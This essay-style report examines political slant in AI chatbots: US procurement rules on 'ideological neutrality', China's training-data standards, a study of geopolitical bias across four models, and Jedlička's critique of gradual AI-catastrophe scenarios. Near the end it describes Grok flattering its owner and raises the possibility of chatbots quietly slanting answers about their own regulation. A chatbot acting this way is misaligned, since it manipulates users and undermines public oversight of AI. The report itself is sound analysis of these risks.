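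The order cites real failures, including an image model that changed the race or sex of historical figures. It also says the government should be hesitant to regulate models in the private market. But the only dogma it names is "diversity, equity, and inclusion", under which it lists concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. How far racism is systemic is partly a question of evidence, and the order signals to suppliers that they may lose a contract if their models give one kind of answer.

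The White House budget office (OMB) issued the detailed guidance that December. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) restates the neutrality rule without mentioning diversity. It lets agencies ask suppliers for system prompts, bias test results and details of any changes made to satisfy foreign governments. Much of this information would help anyone trying to detect a slant in any direction, but the guidance does not require suppliers to publish it.

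The GSA's draft terms of March 2026 were stricter. They dropped the exception for judgments that users can see, and barred a system from refusing a request because of the supplier's own policies. They also let the government test models against its own benchmarks without revealing them, so a company could have failed a political test without learning what the test was.

Industry and civil-liberties groups objected, and the GSA revised the clause. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) dates the final version to 28 September. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that the GSA had removed the ban on partisan judgments and now required suppliers to make "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity. The government kept the right to test for "unsolicited ideological content" and to suspend a model at any time.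 Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, said in FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’* that she did not know exactly what that phrase meant and that it could be code for excluding content the government disliked.

It is unclear whether any of this has changed what the public hears. Brookings found no evidence in 2025 that mainstream chatbots other than Grok had moved right to suit Washington, but it ran its tests before most of these rules existed. The government can certainly hurt a supplier. ExecutiveGov's *GSA Issues Draft AI Contract Terms* (2026) reports that the administration ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's Claude after a dispute over restrictions on its military use. That dispute was not about political slant, but other companies will have seen that they can lose government business by refusing its demands.

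The demand may now extend beyond purchasing. On 1 December 2026 Vice President JD Vance said that the makers of nearly every powerful model are progressive and secular, and that without accountability they will build their worldview into every answer. He asked Congress to protect free speech. The New Republic's *The Right's "Liberal Bias" Con Is Alive and Well* quotes him and says there is no evidence that companies are secretly doing this. Audits do find a left lean in most leading models, but they don't show that anyone intended it. Depending on its wording, a law could protect variety among chatbots or let whoever is in office influence their answers.

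### A state that sets the terms

China goes further, with requirements that also cover training. Its national standard for generative AI services, translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), took effect on 1 November 2025. CSET said of an earlier draft that the main aim was to stop AI systems from generating content the Communist Party objects to. That includes pornography, hate speech and copyright infringement, which many governments restrict, but also criticism of the Party's monopoly on power. A related draft on training data, also translated by CSET, lists violations of "Socialist Core Values" first among the risks.

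According to a guide by the compliance firm Tech Jacks Solutions, developers must clean a dataset before registering their service with the regulator if more than 5 per cent of it is illegal or contrary to those values. They must also maintain a library of forbidden keywords and update it every week. A bias that enters through the training data is harder to remove than one in a system prompt, because deleting an instruction doesn't change what the model has learned. But CSET doubts that the state can enforce the stricter measures, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and replace their models often.

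One experiment suggests that a Chinese model can absorb views the Chinese government would dislike. In *Geopolitical alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked four models to rate two technical proposals from 0 to 100, one for a shared customs platform and one for reporting cyberattacks. He changed only the country or bloc that supposedly supported each proposal. The table shows how many points lower the average rating was when the supporter was China instead of the United States.

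| Model | Rating only | Rating with a short reason |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13.9 | 12.0 |
| Claude Sonnet | 17.5 | 18.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.1 | 15.8 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 0.4 | 13.3 |

DeepSeek treated Chinese-backed and American-backed proposals alike until it had to give reasons. Then it marked down the Chinese-backed ones about as much as the American models did, and mentioned concerns about data sharing and trust. The test used only two proposals and ten runs for each combination, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that models from rival states are independent of each other.

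Some of these controls are easier to undo than others. Grok's users can leave, and Musk can change his mind. American voters can replace the officials who write purchasing rules, and OMB's memorandum lapses in December 2027 unless the director extends it. Chinese citizens can't vote out the Party that sets their standards, so those standards are the most likely of these controls to last for generations, though they would do so by protecting a political order much older than chatbots.

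### What the gradual scenarios leave out

Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that stories of slow AI catastrophe are implausible because they leave out society's reactions. He mainly criticises the accounts by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues. He says both describe how one harm makes the next more likely, but not how harm provokes a response that limits it. In both, he says, the public slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. He expects the future to branch, with some paths leading to disempowerment and others to backlash, regulation or open conflict.

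People act on what they believe a technology is doing, and those beliefs can have effects whether or not they are correct. If enough customers think a bank is about to fail, their withdrawals will make it fail. Similarly, voters who regard chatbots as partisan will discount what they read, which limits any influence. This seems to be happening to some extent. Sean Westwood, whose group wrote the *Washington Post*'s test questions, says that Democrats and Republicans both distrust AI's neutrality and keep it "at arm's length from their votes", according to The Western Journal's *Washington Post Investigates AI Bias, Finds Every Major Chatbot Is Liberal* (2026). Distrust is a crude defence, though, because politicians can direct it at a chatbot whose answers are accurate, and it doesn't protect people who trust a slanted one.

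Jedlička next identifies organised resistance as an omission. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. He sees early equivalents in hunger strikes against AI companies, attempts to poison training data, and Hollywood writers' 2023 demands for rules on AI. Opposition to data centres has become strong enough for Vance to address it. In The Blaze's *JD Vance to Steve Deace* (2026), he attributes it to a wish for local control and accepts that rising electricity bills are a real problem.

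These protests show that the public is not passive about AI, but they concern jobs, land and bills, which people can see. People would find it harder to notice that they had all heard the same five considerations about the border. Jedlička admits that the protests are too small to stop AI from spreading, and that the machine-breakers' direct effect was often short-lived.

Conflict could break up a consensus that argument had failed to shift. Jedlička imagines a bloc of people whose livelihoods depend on AI facing a movement of people who have lost work or autonomy because of it. The possibility of such a conflict makes a quiet, permanent convergence less likely, but a civil war that restored variety of opinion would also be a catastrophe. Jedlička thinks the printing press probably played some part in the wars of early modern Europe, and he warns that a failed uprising can strengthen the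 existing order for decades.

Regulation and differences between countries are the parts of his argument that recent events support best. He doubts AI will have the same effect worldwide because the European Union, China and the United States have such different institutions. The GSA's retreat is a small example of the negative feedback he has in mind, since organised criticism changed a government's rules on political content in about six months. However, that criticism came from companies and lawyers responding to a published text, which a chatbot's default slant doesn't have.

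Jedlička makes a strong case against expecting gradual catastrophe. The case is weaker as evidence that correction will succeed, which he does not claim. He writes that societies have often escaped technological traps, but that relying on this record would be survivorship bias, because AI could disrupt self-correction in ways that earlier inventions did not.

### One consensus or separate camps

If people chose their chatbots by party, they might split into separate camps. Partisan chatbots already exist. Gab's chatbot Arya scored at the far right on both quizzes that Brookings used, and rated Democrats 20 out of 100 and Republicans 70. It was also unreliable. Arya changed its answer on 42.5 per cent of the 80 questions when Brookings repeated them, and sometimes scrambled the words "strongly agree".

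Much less is known about demand. Brookings reports that Stanford researchers found users tend to prefer models that agree with them, whereas participants in Westwood's study preferred neutral ones. Both could be true, because people often see an answer close to their own view as neutral. But when people choose which product to use, price, habit and whatever their employer has installed may matter more than politics.

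Suppose a population consists of two camps of equal size, averaging 30 and 70 on a scale of 0 to 100, each with a standard deviation of 15. In the table, everyone has a pull weight of 0.2.

| Chatbots used | Gap between camps | Spread within each camp | Spread overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 15 | 25 |
| One, at 50 | 32 | 12 | 20 |
| Two, at 40 and 60 | 36 | 12 | 21.6 |
| Two, at 20 and 80 | 44 | 12 | 25.1 |

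A market of partisan chatbots drives the camps apart only if each chatbot is more extreme than its average user. In the last row, each camp becomes a fifth more uniform and moves further from the other, but the overall spread hardly changes, so a pollster who looked only at the spread would miss both changes.

Division protects against a single permanent consensus because each side has an interest in exposing flaws in the other's chatbot, as Musk and Altman already do. But dissenters within a camp are often best placed to persuade the rest, and there would be fewer of them. Two entrenched camps could also do lasting harm by making a country very hard to govern.

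### How the television networks lost their hold

The audience of the three American television networks, whose news programmes dominated the dinner hour into the 1970s, once looked just as captive. Then cable channels multiplied, with CNN starting in 1980 and Fox News in 1996, and the internet followed. Many viewers left because there was something else to watch, so the networks' shared picture of the world broke up without everyone first having to notice its slant.

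Chatbots should in one respect be easier to replace than broadcasters, because anyone with enough computing power can download and adapt an open model such as Llama or DeepSeek. A new broadcaster needed a licence or a cable network.

Fox News hired its own journalists, however, whereas a new chatbot may depend on another company's technology. Truth Search, the chatbot of Trump's social network Truth Social, runs on technology from the AI company Perplexity. Its owners had got it to cite only a handful of conservative outlets in the Brookings tests, but its answers still came out left of centre on both quizzes.

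Owners also have more direct control over a chatbot than they had over a newsroom. A network executive who wanted a different slant had to work through reporters and editors, who could argue, leak or resign, but an instruction to a model takes effect in every conversation at once. Viewers who doubted a news bulletin could also discuss it with others who had seen it, whereas chatbot users may well take their doubts to the chatbot itself.

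### Would anyone notice in time?

Psychologists use the term reactance for the urge to push back when something seems to threaten one's freedom. Jedlička expects it to limit AI's influence, but people only push back against influence they notice. Users noticed Grok's changes because they were abrupt, because many of the answers appeared in public on X, and because Musk announced some of the changes himself. Someone who has always received accurate answers with the same mild slant has nothing to compare them with. The cases we know about are the ones that were easiest to detect, so they make detection look easier than it is.

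Auditors can look for political bias on the public's behalf, provided they agree on what counts as bias. OpenAI told Fox News that fewer than 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's responses show detectable political bias. In a *Washington Post* test a few months later, most of GPT-5.5's short answers gave only the left-leaning side. The two tests covered very different questions and defined bias differently, so a company and its critics can both cite data. Brookings knows of no shared industry-wide benchmark and points out that outsiders can't properly check the developers' own tests.

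Correction would be harder still if AI also shaped the debate about AI. People will ask chatbots whether chatbots are biased, whether the government should regulate them, and whether their owners can be trusted. Grok's answers to the last question have changed. In November 2024 it called its owner, Elon Musk, a major spreader of misinformation, and in 2025 it compared him favourably with historical and religious figures. Such extreme flattery attracts ridicule, but a chatbot that listed the drawbacks of regulation slightly more often than the benefits probably would not. There is hardly any evidence on whether today's models do this.

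A delay in correcting a mistaken consensus matters more the faster the means of correction decay. Suppose the consensus has a 20 per cent chance of ending in its first year. If that chance stays the same every year, the mistake will almost certainly end eventually. If growing dependence on AI cuts the chance by a tenth each year, there is a 12 per cent probability that the mistake is never corrected. If the chance halves each year, that probability is 65 per cent, and nearly all the corrections that do happen come in the first three years.

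These rates are invented, and the events of 2025 and 2026 show no sign of such a decline. Journalists, rival companies and campaigners found faults in chatbots and in government rules, and sometimes got them changed within days or months. But a problem can be hard to undo even after people notice it. Jedlička's example is fossil fuels, whose effect on the climate became clear only after economies depended on them.
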